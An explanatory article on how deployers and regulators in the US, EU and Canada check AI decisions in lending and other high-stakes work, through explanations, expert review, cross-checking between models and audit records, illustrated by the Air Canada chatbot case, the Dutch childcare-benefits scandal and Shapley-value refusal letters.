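# How companies check AI decisions in high-stakes work: explanations, expert review, cross-checking between models, and audit records

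## What are these four controls, and what problem do they address?

Banks, insurers, employers and hospitals use AI to help decide who gets a loan, whether a claim is genuine, whom to interview and which patient to treat first. These decisions are high-stakes because each can seriously affect a person's money, job, health, rights or safety, and a run of bad ones can threaten the organisation itself. Most of these organisations buy access to the AI from a provider, the company that builds the model or system. The organisation that uses it in its own work and answers for the results is called the deployer.

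Deployers commonly hear that they should obtain an explanation for each significant decision, keep people expert enough to judge it, have more than one model check it, and store records that let someone reconstruct it later. Parts of this advice appear in quite different sources. TechTarget's *Build accountability into AI to drive business value*, written for executives, recommends decision logs and a register of model versions. Paul (2026), in *The AI Governance Handbook*, gives programmers code for an audit log and for passing cases to a person. Neither source is evidence that the controls work.

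### Why a deployer often cannot say why

Many AI products now on sale run on a language model, an AI system trained to predict text. Its developers feed it an enormous quantity of text and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well which piece of text (a word or part of a word) comes next. They then train it further to make its answers more useful. The model writes an answer by calculating a probability for every possible next piece, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

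A traditional credit scorecard might add 20 points for five years of trading and subtract 30 for a missed payment, so a clerk can see why an applicant fell short. When a language model outputs "refuse", the decision instead comes from a calculation spread across billions of parameters, and researchers, including those who work for the providers, can trace only parts of it.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving an answer. The trace is of limited use as an explanation, both because providers often withhold it and show a shortened version, called a reasoning summary, and because researchers doubt how far the trace reflects what determined the answer.

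The provider holds the model's parameters and training data, and a software firm between the provider and the deployer may have added instructions that the deployer never sees. The provider can also update or withdraw the model. Even if the model stays the same, it usually selects each piece of its output partly by chance, so the same file can produce a different answer on a second run. Some providers publish their parameters, which lets a deployer run the model on its own machines and keep the version fixed. This solves the access problem but doesn't explain why the model recommended a particular refusal.

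AI agents increase the risk further because they take actions, such as sending a payment or changing a file, as well as giving advice. An agent at a lender could refuse an application and send the rejection letter before any employee had looked at the case.

Even so, the deployer remains responsible. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to its reply, customers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the website ruled out claims after travel. The airline refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its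 website, whether it came from a static page or the chatbot. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The evidence in the case is more instructive than the outcome, because the sum was tiny and a small-claims ruling in British Columbia does not settle the law elsewhere. Moffatt, the customer, had a better record of what the chatbot said than Air Canada did. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of its reply, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was and did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on.

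### The four controls in one loan decision

Suppose a lender buys access to a language model to assess small-business loans. A bakery with six employees asks for $80,000 to open a second shop. The lender's software passes the model the application form, two years of accounts, twelve months of bank statements and a credit report. The output is a recommendation to refuse the loan, but a loan officer makes the final decision. The bakery is sound. Its takings fell sharply in March and April because the owner closed the shop to replace the ovens.

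Explanations are meant to catch answers reached for bad reasons. The officer cannot test a bare "refuse". If the lender requires the system to give its reasons and the figures behind them, the output might cite unstable cash flow in March and April. The officer can then check the bank statements, see two terrible months and ten ordinary ones, and call the owner. The explanation may also reveal a reason that the lender cannot lawfully use. However, a language model can produce a fluent, sensible explanation regardless of the real cause, so it may cite cash flow when the bakery's postcode was the deciding factor.

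Expert review addresses the problem that the people handling a model's answer may not know enough to question it. An officer who has lent to shops for fifteen years will see two months with little or no income followed by a full recovery, suspect building work, and ask for the builder's invoices. A colleague who has only processed the model's recommendations may look at the same statements and agree with the refusal. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias, and inexperienced staff have little knowledge of their own to check it against. The lender therefore has to keep officers who could have assessed the bakery on their own and let them overrule the model.

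In cross-checking, a second model answers the same question or reviews the first model's answer, to catch errors the first model misses. Here the lender could send the bakery's file to a model from another provider and leave out the first recommendation. If the second model recommends approval, the lender still does not know which model is right, but it knows the file is worth an hour of a senior officer's time. If both models recommend refusal, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes.

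Audit records are for decisions that nobody could otherwise reconstruct afterwards. Suppose the owner complains eight months later, when the officer has left and the provider has replaced the model. Running the file again would show only what the new model recommends. The lender can answer the complaint if it stored a record on the day of the decision, containing the documents as the model received them, the model version, the output, the second model's answer, who made the decision, and why. TechTarget lists questions that a business must be able to answer when a regulator asks, including which model version produced the decision and who approved that version's deployment.

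The controls depend on one another. Without an explanation, the officer has to redo the whole assessment to find the fault in it. If there is no record, nobody can later tell whether the officer looked at the statements or just clicked "confirm".

### Where the ideas come from

All four controls are older than language models. Banks have long used statistical models to price loans and estimate losses. In guidance such as the US Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, bank supervisors expect these models to be tested and given "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who did not build the model and who have the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. Explanation and expert review both draw partly on this practice. But bank validators could usually read a model's equation and ask why it included a given variable, whereas a lender that buys a language model has no such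 equation to read.

The two-person rule comes from accounting. The employee who enters a supplier's invoice may not also approve the payment, so theft requires two people to collude, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes. The rule does little if the approver signs everything without checking it, and human review of AI usually fails the same way.

Cross-checking resembles redundancy in safety engineering, where designers install two or more components to do the same job. The benefit of a second component depends on its failing independently of the first. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 flights, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same flight once in a million flights (1,000 × 1,000). But if a design flaw they share causes every failure, both will fail together once in 1,000 flights, as often as one sensor alone.

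The fourth control borrows from financial auditing. An auditor picks entries from a company's books and traces each one back to an invoice, a contract or a bank statement. If no such document exists, the auditor cannot confirm the entry, even if it is correct.

### A case without them: the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch state reimburses part of parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the national data protection authority, investigated the scheme. In 2013 the tax administration, which ran the scheme, began to score applications with a "risk classification model". The model was far simpler than a language model, and it was one of several causes of the childcare benefits scandal.

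Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the scoring worked, drawing largely on the authority's investigation and on parliamentary papers. The model's developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The model then scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. The office automatically approved applications with low scores. Those with the highest scores went to a civil servant for manual review, and the family's payments stopped.

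A civil servant reviewed the suspicious cases without any information about why a score was high, but could still label the applicant a fraudster. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications got no answer or were refused one. A missing signature could be enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros. The office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and some lost their homes. The government resigned in January 2021, as DW's *Dutch government resigns over child benefits scandal* (2021) reported.

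The government disputed one part of Amnesty's analysis, arguing that a yes-or-no field for Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for processing data on dual nationality, according to *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The four controls might have prevented some of this harm. A stated reason for each score would have shown the citizenship factor to every caseworker who handled a flagged file. A second model might also have exposed it, but not if its builders had used the same past classifications, because both models would then have reflected the same suspicions. Other harms did not come from the scoring, so controls on a model would not have addressed them. Officials had to recover enough money to cover the cost of the anti-fraud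 operation. When they received a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they searched the database themselves and investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

Poor records then made the damage slow to repair. *De informatiehuishouding van Toeslagen* (2021), a report by the Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed, the inspectorate for government information, found that the benefits office kept no single file for each parent. Its two main systems worked without trouble for most benefit awards. But once a case went to manual handling, staff saved material on network drives, in personal mailboxes and in locally built applications. The records were therefore worst in contested cases, where families most needed them. Anyone assembling one family's history might have to search at least 11 places. At first, a complete file took 400 hours to put together, partly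 because staff had to black out certain details.

The state secretary responsible told parliament that the government had destroyed 8,938 appeal files, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Snels (GroenLinks) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020). It destroyed 7,087 of these between January and April 2020, when parents were already asking to see their files, and when the state secretary answered, nobody could yet tell whose they were.

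In April 2026, two state secretaries told parliament about a closed storage area containing at least 64 million other files, all unsorted, which officials had not searched when the parliamentary inquiries asked for documents (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, 2026). The tax administration had set it up in 2019, partly to comply with privacy and archive law, and had moved files there in bulk without indexing them (Accountancy Vanmorgen, *Fiscus vindt ‘datakluis’ met 64 miljoen bestanden*, 2026). The cabinet said it had so far seen no sign that anyone withheld the files on purpose.

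## Which of the controls are required by law, and which are only advised?

Some places legally require explanations, human review or records for some decisions. Some guidance advises checking one language model with another, but the law almost never requires it. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever software they used. People in the European Union can already demand an explanation of a fully automated decision, and wider duties on human oversight and logging start there in December 2027.

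The documents also differ in legal force. A company that breaks a statute or a regulation risks a fine or a lawsuit. Supervisory guidance describes what a bank's supervisor considers good practice. The supervisor may question a bank that departs from it, but the bank has not broken the law by doing so. A voluntary standard binds a company only if the company promises to follow it, usually in a contract.

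### American guidance on bank models leaves out language models

On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that described effective challenge, with a shorter set of principles. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had adopted it in 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, sets out the new principles. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, announced the same text to national banks and rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

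Effective challenge remained after the change. The agencies still look for reviewers with expertise, independence and standing at every stage, from a model's development to its routine use. A validator whose manager earns a bonus when the model launches is not fully independent, even if the analysis is good. Effective challenge examines the model as a whole, while a loan officer who reads the bakery's bank statements and overrules a refusal is reviewing a single decision. A bank could do either one well and neglect the other.

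The guidance also mentions comparison between models. Validation includes checking whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose, and the agencies accept that for some models, measuring interpretability or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than examining the underlying theory. For example, a lender might run last year's 5,000 applications through both its new model and its old scorecard, then study the files on which they disagree. The lender would do this cross-checking before launch or at a periodic review, and does not have to run each new application through a second model.

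The agencies also advise banks to assess the combined risk from their models, called aggregate risk, as well as the risk from each one. Several models may rely on the same assumptions, data or methods and so go wrong at the same time. Suppose a bank uses one forecast of house prices in its models for pricing mortgages, estimating losses and setting capital. If the forecast is too optimistic, all three models will be wrong while appearing sound, so their agreement should not reassure anyone who knows they share a forecast.

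SR 26-2's brief guidance on records is that adequate documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions, and that a model inventory should contain enough information for the bank to understand the models' risks. If a bank uses internal audit to review model risk management, the auditors generally evaluate whether it is rigorous and do not repeat the validation. Although a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, the agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to learn how the vendor's model works and to have someone validate it.

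All of this is advice. The agencies say the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not receive supervisory criticism for failing to comply. According to a footnote, they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

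The larger problem for a bank that uses a language model is that the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI. The agencies left both out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's existing risk management should determine the controls on them instead. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit model but not the language model that recommended refusing the bakery, even though the language model is far harder to inspect.

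One practical reason for the exclusion is that many of the old tests don't work on a vendor's language model, as *Control 3.8a*, a technical guide to governing Microsoft's Copilot assistant, points out. A bank cannot independently re-derive the model or vary its parameters to see how sensitive the results are. Banks still need to decide what to do instead, and an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), complained that the agencies had left bankers to work that out themselves. In April the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI.

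### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC addressed part of the gap on November 4, 2026, when Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced a framework for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order published in October, and the term covers even an ordinary customer-service chatbot. The OCC disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of such systems and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the text.

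The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six pillars:

- Purpose: what the system may do. The lender might state in writing that its model can recommend a refusal but cannot send the letter.
- Risk: what happens if an output or action is wrong.
- Control: safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions, including human review, model risk management, privacy and cybersecurity.
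- Oversight: who monitors the system and who answers for its use.
- Resilience: how the bank detects a failure, contains it and keeps working.
- Assurance: the evidence that the controls still operate, from testing, documentation, vendor management and internal audit.

The passages on human review are the most demanding. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or halt an action, and approvals that move too fast for anyone to intervene may undermine oversight. Examiners may therefore check more than whether someone approved the action. *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, highlights the OCC's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click".

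Banks already have a duty to explain refusals to applicants in a notice. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) says that when examiners judge how risky a use of AI is, one factor is whether the bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for that notice.

According to another article in the National Law Review, the framework's considerations include records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. These records are also useful during an examination. Activity outside a system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable, so a bank needs to be able to compare what an agent did with what it was permitted to do. Law firms have longer lists, which include source documents, overrides and system changes. Those lists are sensible, but they are lawyers' advice, not OCC text.

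The framework suggests that uses with serious consequences, rapid change or a high degree of autonomy may warrant more frequent or more thorough internal audit and independent challenge, its counterpart to effective challenge. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) gives as one reason that a single validation before launch may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary from run to run, or whose behaviour changes when a vendor updates the model or someone edits its instructions.

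The OCC's framework for bank use of "super intelligence" created no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls the framework notable "as much for what it does not do as for what it does". Almost all of the framework's points are worded with "may" or "could", and the component-by-component summary in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) keeps this wording throughout. For example, a bank "may document" what a system is designed to do, and the intensity of its controls "could increase" with the consequences of failure.

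An examiner also cannot easily turn a departure from the framework into a formal finding. Examiners usually make such a finding by issuing a "matter requiring attention", which identifies a problem that the bank must correct. Under standards that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation put into effect on November 2, 2026, they can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. Crowell & Moring concludes that ignoring the framework is not, by itself, either of these.

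AI is now a standing topic in routine bank examinations by the OCC and the Federal Reserve, according to a Reuters story cited by Tolomia (2026), but the agencies were mainly gathering facts and had not mandated specific practices. State regulators published their own examination framework in September 2026. A bank that tells a state examiner it uses no AI could still have to produce its software inventory and list of approved tools, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. A bank without records will find such questions hard to answer, even if no rule required it to keep them in the form the examiner wants.

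### Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit

The strongest American duty to explain decisions comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. They apply to creditors generally, not just banks. A creditor that refuses an application must state its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under Regulation B, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" (quoted in The WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*).

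A legal summary on Mondaq notes that a lender cannot meet this duty by citing its internal standards or by telling the applicant that the score was too low. "Cash takings fell sharply in March and April" would be specific enough for the bakery, but it would also have to be the actual reason for the refusal. If the language model had recommended refusal because of the bakery's postcode, the lender would unknowingly break the rule by citing cash flow. Small businesses have this protection as well as consumers, though a business with revenue above $1 million has to request the reasons in writing.

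In Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, concluded that creditors must give applicants a specific statement of reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for the creditor to identify those reasons accurately. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the regulation's sample form if it didn't match the real one.

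Circular 2022-03 is no longer in force. The CFPB withdrew it on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), and the National Consumer Law Center counts 67 documents withdrawn that day (NCLC, 2025). According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. A lender that wants to rely on Circular 2023-03 should check its current status with the bureau.

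Creditors must still give specific reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation, and a circular only interprets it. Neither the statute nor the regulation makes an exception for software that the creditor cannot understand. Lenders have lost the regulator's plain statement to that effect, and applicants have lost some assurance that the regulator will act on it. Consumer lawyers can still cite the withdrawn documents in litigation, and NCLC has published advice on how to do so.

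The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three main changes, none of them to refusal notices. One does affect how useful an explanation is, because the bureau removed every reference to disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking rule can be discriminatory because of its effects. A lender that discovers its model relies on postcodes may therefore face less risk under the federal regulation than it did a year ago, although it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute.

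Regulation B also requires creditors to keep applications, the information they used to evaluate them and the reasons they gave, generally for 25 months in consumer cases and 12 months for most small-business credit. The bakery's owner complained after eight months, so those records should still exist. But the rule dates from a time of paper files and scorecards, and it doesn't mention model versions or the instructions a software firm gave the model. It also doesn't require a person to review the decision.

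### European law covers more, but much of it starts later

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the result. Under Article 15, anyone subject to such a decision can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

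Having a clerk sign each decision does not necessarily exempt a company from these rules if an automated score has in effect decided the case. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer's finances as inadequate. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough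 to show how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

Trade secrecy doesn't automatically excuse a company from explaining a decision either. If the company considers the information confidential, it must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A deployer may owe an explanation that only its provider can supply, so when it buys the system, it needs the provider's written agreement to help.

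The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, comes closest to requiring three of the four controls together. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. The category probably doesn't include AI for assessing a loan to a limited company or handling a car insurance claim.

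Several of the duties apply to the provider. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its limits, and how to read its logs. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

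Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short enough that logs could be gone before someone complains. If the bakery's owner were an individual borrower in Europe and the lender deleted its logs after six months, a complaint made at eight months would come too late for anyone to check them. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

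Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions that are based on the output of most listed high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to fully automated decisions, but Article 86 also covers the far more common case in which a model recommends and an employee decides. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

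Under Article 25, a deployer can legally become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts a general-purpose language model to a high-risk use that the model's maker did not intend. A bank that connects a general chatbot to its consumer loan applications could owe the duties in Articles 12 to 14 as well as those in Article 26, even though it did not build the model and cannot inspect it.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment this year moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same list of uses but is in a different chapter from the others, so its starting date is open to some argument. Until then, the GDPR remains the main European source of a right to an explanation.

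### Canada's guideline and the voluntary standards

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has a guideline on model risk management, E-23, that takes effect on May 1, 2027, for federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, so it covers a language model that helps assess loans. Under E-23, institutions should keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, document them, and have people independent of the developers review them. They should also consider explainability when choosing and assessing a model. E-23 is not a statute, but the supervisor expects institutions to follow it. The American agencies state no such expectation for SR 26-2.

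Companies outside banking often use two voluntary documents. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It has no certification scheme. The framework groups the work of managing AI risk under the headings govern, map, measure and manage, and lists explainability as one characteristic of trustworthy AI. It also recommends regular assessment by people who did not develop the system, which is similar to effective challenge in banking.

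ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. The requirements include internal audits at planned intervals, and an outside body can certify the system. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has such a system and follows it, but it is weak evidence about any individual decision, because a certified lender could still refuse the bakery for a bad reason.

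### Does any law require a second model?

A few provisions cover something close to cross-checking between models, but none requires it. SR 26-2 mentions benchmarking against other models as one option in validation, but it is guidance and excludes language models. The OCC's framework lists "LLM-as-a-judge" testing, in which one language model grades another's outputs, as a possible source of assurance. This is a way to test a system, and the framework creates no duties. Article 15 of the AI Act allows but does not require providers to make high-risk systems more robust through technical redundancy, such as a backup.

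The nearest thing to a legal duty to cross-check between models is a rule requiring checks by people. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, the deployer generally may not act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

None of these instruments requires a deployer to send an individual decision to a second language model. A contract or an industry-specific rule might. A company might also choose cross-checking as a way to meet a general duty of accuracy. A vendor that sells cross-checking as a compliance requirement should be able to name the provision that requires it.

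The table sets the controls against the instruments as they stand in December 2026.

| Instrument | Explanation | Expert review | Cross-checking | Records | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (US) | Interpretability measures, as one validation method | Effective challenge of models | Benchmarking, as one validation method | Documentation and model inventory | Guidance; excludes generative and agentic AI |
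| OCC framework, Bulletin 2026-54 (US) | Whether outputs trace to reasons fit for a refusal notice | Reviewers may need expertise, time and authority | One model may grade another in testing | Enough to reconstruct significant actions | Aid for examiners; no new duties |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Specific principal reasons for refusing credit | None | None | Applications and reasons, generally for 12 or 25 months | Law |
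| GDPR (EU) | Meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions | Human intervention on request | None | General duty to demonstrate compliance | Law |
| AI Act (EU) | Articles 13 and 86 | Articles 14 and 26 | None by a second model; two people for remote biometric matches | Articles 12, 19 and 26; logs for at least six months | Law; high-risk duties start December 2027 or August 2028 |
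| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | A factor in choosing and assessing models | Independent review of models | No duty for individual decisions | Documentation and model inventory | Supervisory guideline from May 2027 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Recommended | Assessment by people outside the development team | None | Recommended | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Information for users and others affected | Defined roles and competence | None | Documented procedures and internal audits | Voluntary; open to certification |

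## What kinds of explanation can a company get for an AI decision?

Laws that require an explanation rarely specify how to produce one. For a refused loan, a lender might obtain a calculation of how much each input raised the risk score, or a description of a change to the application that would have led to approval. If a language model recommended the refusal, the lender might also have a justification the model wrote after its answer, the reasoning it wrote beforehand, or references to pages in the applicant's file. Vendors call all of these explanations, but they provide different information, and some are of little use for a refusal notice.

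### Dividing a score among its inputs

A conventional scoring model takes a fixed list of inputs, called features, and calculates the probability that an applicant will default. Feature attribution divides that probability among the inputs. The best-known method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

For example, a model with two inputs, debt and payment history, might predict a 10% risk of default on average. For one applicant, it predicts 18% when the software fills in only the debt, 14% when it fills in only the payment history, and 30% when it fills in both. The applicant's predicted risk is 20 percentage points above average. The number of those points attributed to debt depends on which input the software fills in first, so the Shapley method tries every order and averages the results.

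| Order | Points from debt | Points from payment history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt first | 18 − 10 = 8 | 30 − 18 = 12 |
| Payment history first | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 12 | 8 |

Debt alone adds 8 points, and payment history alone adds 4. Another 8 points appear only when the same applicant has both problems. The method splits those equally, so debt accounts for 12 points in total and payment history for 8. The shares always add up to the gap between the applicant's prediction and the average.

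Let v(S) be the prediction when the software has filled in the set of inputs S. The Shapley value of input i is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all possible orders of filling in the inputs, where S is the set filled in before i. A model with 20 inputs has about a million such sets (2²⁰), so software often estimates the Shapley values.

### From the figures to a refusal letter

The lender still has to turn 12 and 8 into sentences. It can rank the inputs that raised the applicant's risk, keep the top few, and look up wording for each. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. In this example, the letter would list the level of debt first and payment history second.

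*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a version of Shapley decomposition called Baseline Shapley. This method fills in missing inputs with values from a reference applicant, which keeps the computation manageable.

The choice of reference applicant can change the reasons given in a refusal letter. If the applicant and the reference both owe $30,000, debt contributes nothing to the refusal. If the reference owes $15,000 instead, debt may become the main reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) takes its references from applicants who passed and treats related inputs as one block, so several measures of card debt would produce a single candidate reason. The block with the largest value comes first. The Shapley formula can't determine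 whether the lender chose a suitable reference, or which input within the block the letter should name.

Sometimes the most influential input is itself unexplained. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) includes a Shapley analysis of a model that predicts loan default, trained on data from the lender Home Credit. The most influential input was "EXT_SOURCE_3", a score from an outside source. Low values raised the predicted risk, as expected. But a low score isn't an adequate reason for denying credit under Regulation B, so the lender would also need the reasons behind the score.

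A language model can draft the letter from the figures. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses a prompt containing the three largest Shapley values, the refusal threshold, a comparison with accepted applicants, and an instruction to tailor the explanation to the individual. Because the study examines disparities between social groups, the prompt also includes protected attributes, which the scoring model never used. A lender sending real letters should leave those attributes out of the prompt.

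### When attribution misleads

To calculate a prediction from debt alone, the software has to fill in the missing payment history. For an "interventional" Shapley value, it uses payment histories from other applicants regardless of their debt, while for a "conditional" one it uses only those from applicants with similar debt. The choice makes no difference when the inputs are unrelated, but debt and missed payments usually are related.

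Conditional Shapley values can attribute a decision to an input that the model ignores, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a small example. An equivalent case in lending would be a model that uses only postcodes, where every applicant from one district has low savings and no other applicant does. Savings then predict the model's output as well as the postcode does, so the conditional method divides responsibility equally between them. The refusal letter could cite low savings, which played no part in the decision.

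The interventional version avoids this error but tests the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a company with one month of trading and four years of missed payments. Statisticians disagree about which fault is worse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional value for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland argue that in risk management it can give implausibly large values to highly correlated inputs. For a refusal letter, the interventional value seems better because the letter has to state what the model used. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also favours it for applicants who want to know what would directly improve their chances.

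How the data is prepared also affects the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that with SHAP, the most widely used software for these calculations, grouping ages into brackets could change the explanation a person receives. A lender could exploit this to make age look unimportant.

Researchers call an explanation that names the inputs behind a decision faithful if those inputs are what determined the model's output, and they test this in several ways. The sufficiency test keeps only the named inputs and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. The comprehensiveness test deletes those inputs and checks whether the answer changes. If an applicant's debt and missed payments would each have been enough for a refusal, an explanation that names only debt passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because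 the missed payments still lead to a refusal when debt is deleted. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that a company has to justify its choice of test by what the explanation is for. A vendor's claim that its explanations are "faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor says which test it used.

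Attribution is most useful to the people who build and validate scoring models. Few borrowers could do much with a typical attribution chart, such as the one used in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under the GDPR. Its coloured bars show what raised an applicant's "bad credit" score from an average of 0.30 to 0.68.

### The smallest change that would have reversed the decision

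A counterfactual explanation is usually easier for a borrower to use. It gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Software finds this change by altering the application, running the model again, and keeping the approved version closest to the original.

Suppose the lender in the worked example refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%, and the software replaces one of the applicant's inputs at a time with a typical value. The risk falls to 14% with typical debt and to 18% with a typical payment history. Either change would have led to approval, which the attributions of 12 and 8 points don't show. A finer search might find that $9,000 less debt would have been enough.

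A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have led to approval. To compare changes, the lender needs a common scale and has to decide, for example, whether $9,000 of debt is a bigger change than one missed payment. It also has to exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming five years older. The answer holds only for the model that made the decision, so a letter shouldn't promise approval to someone who pays off the $9,000. A counterfactual also can't safely replace the reasons that Regulation B requires, because the easiest change may involve an input that contributed little to the refusal.

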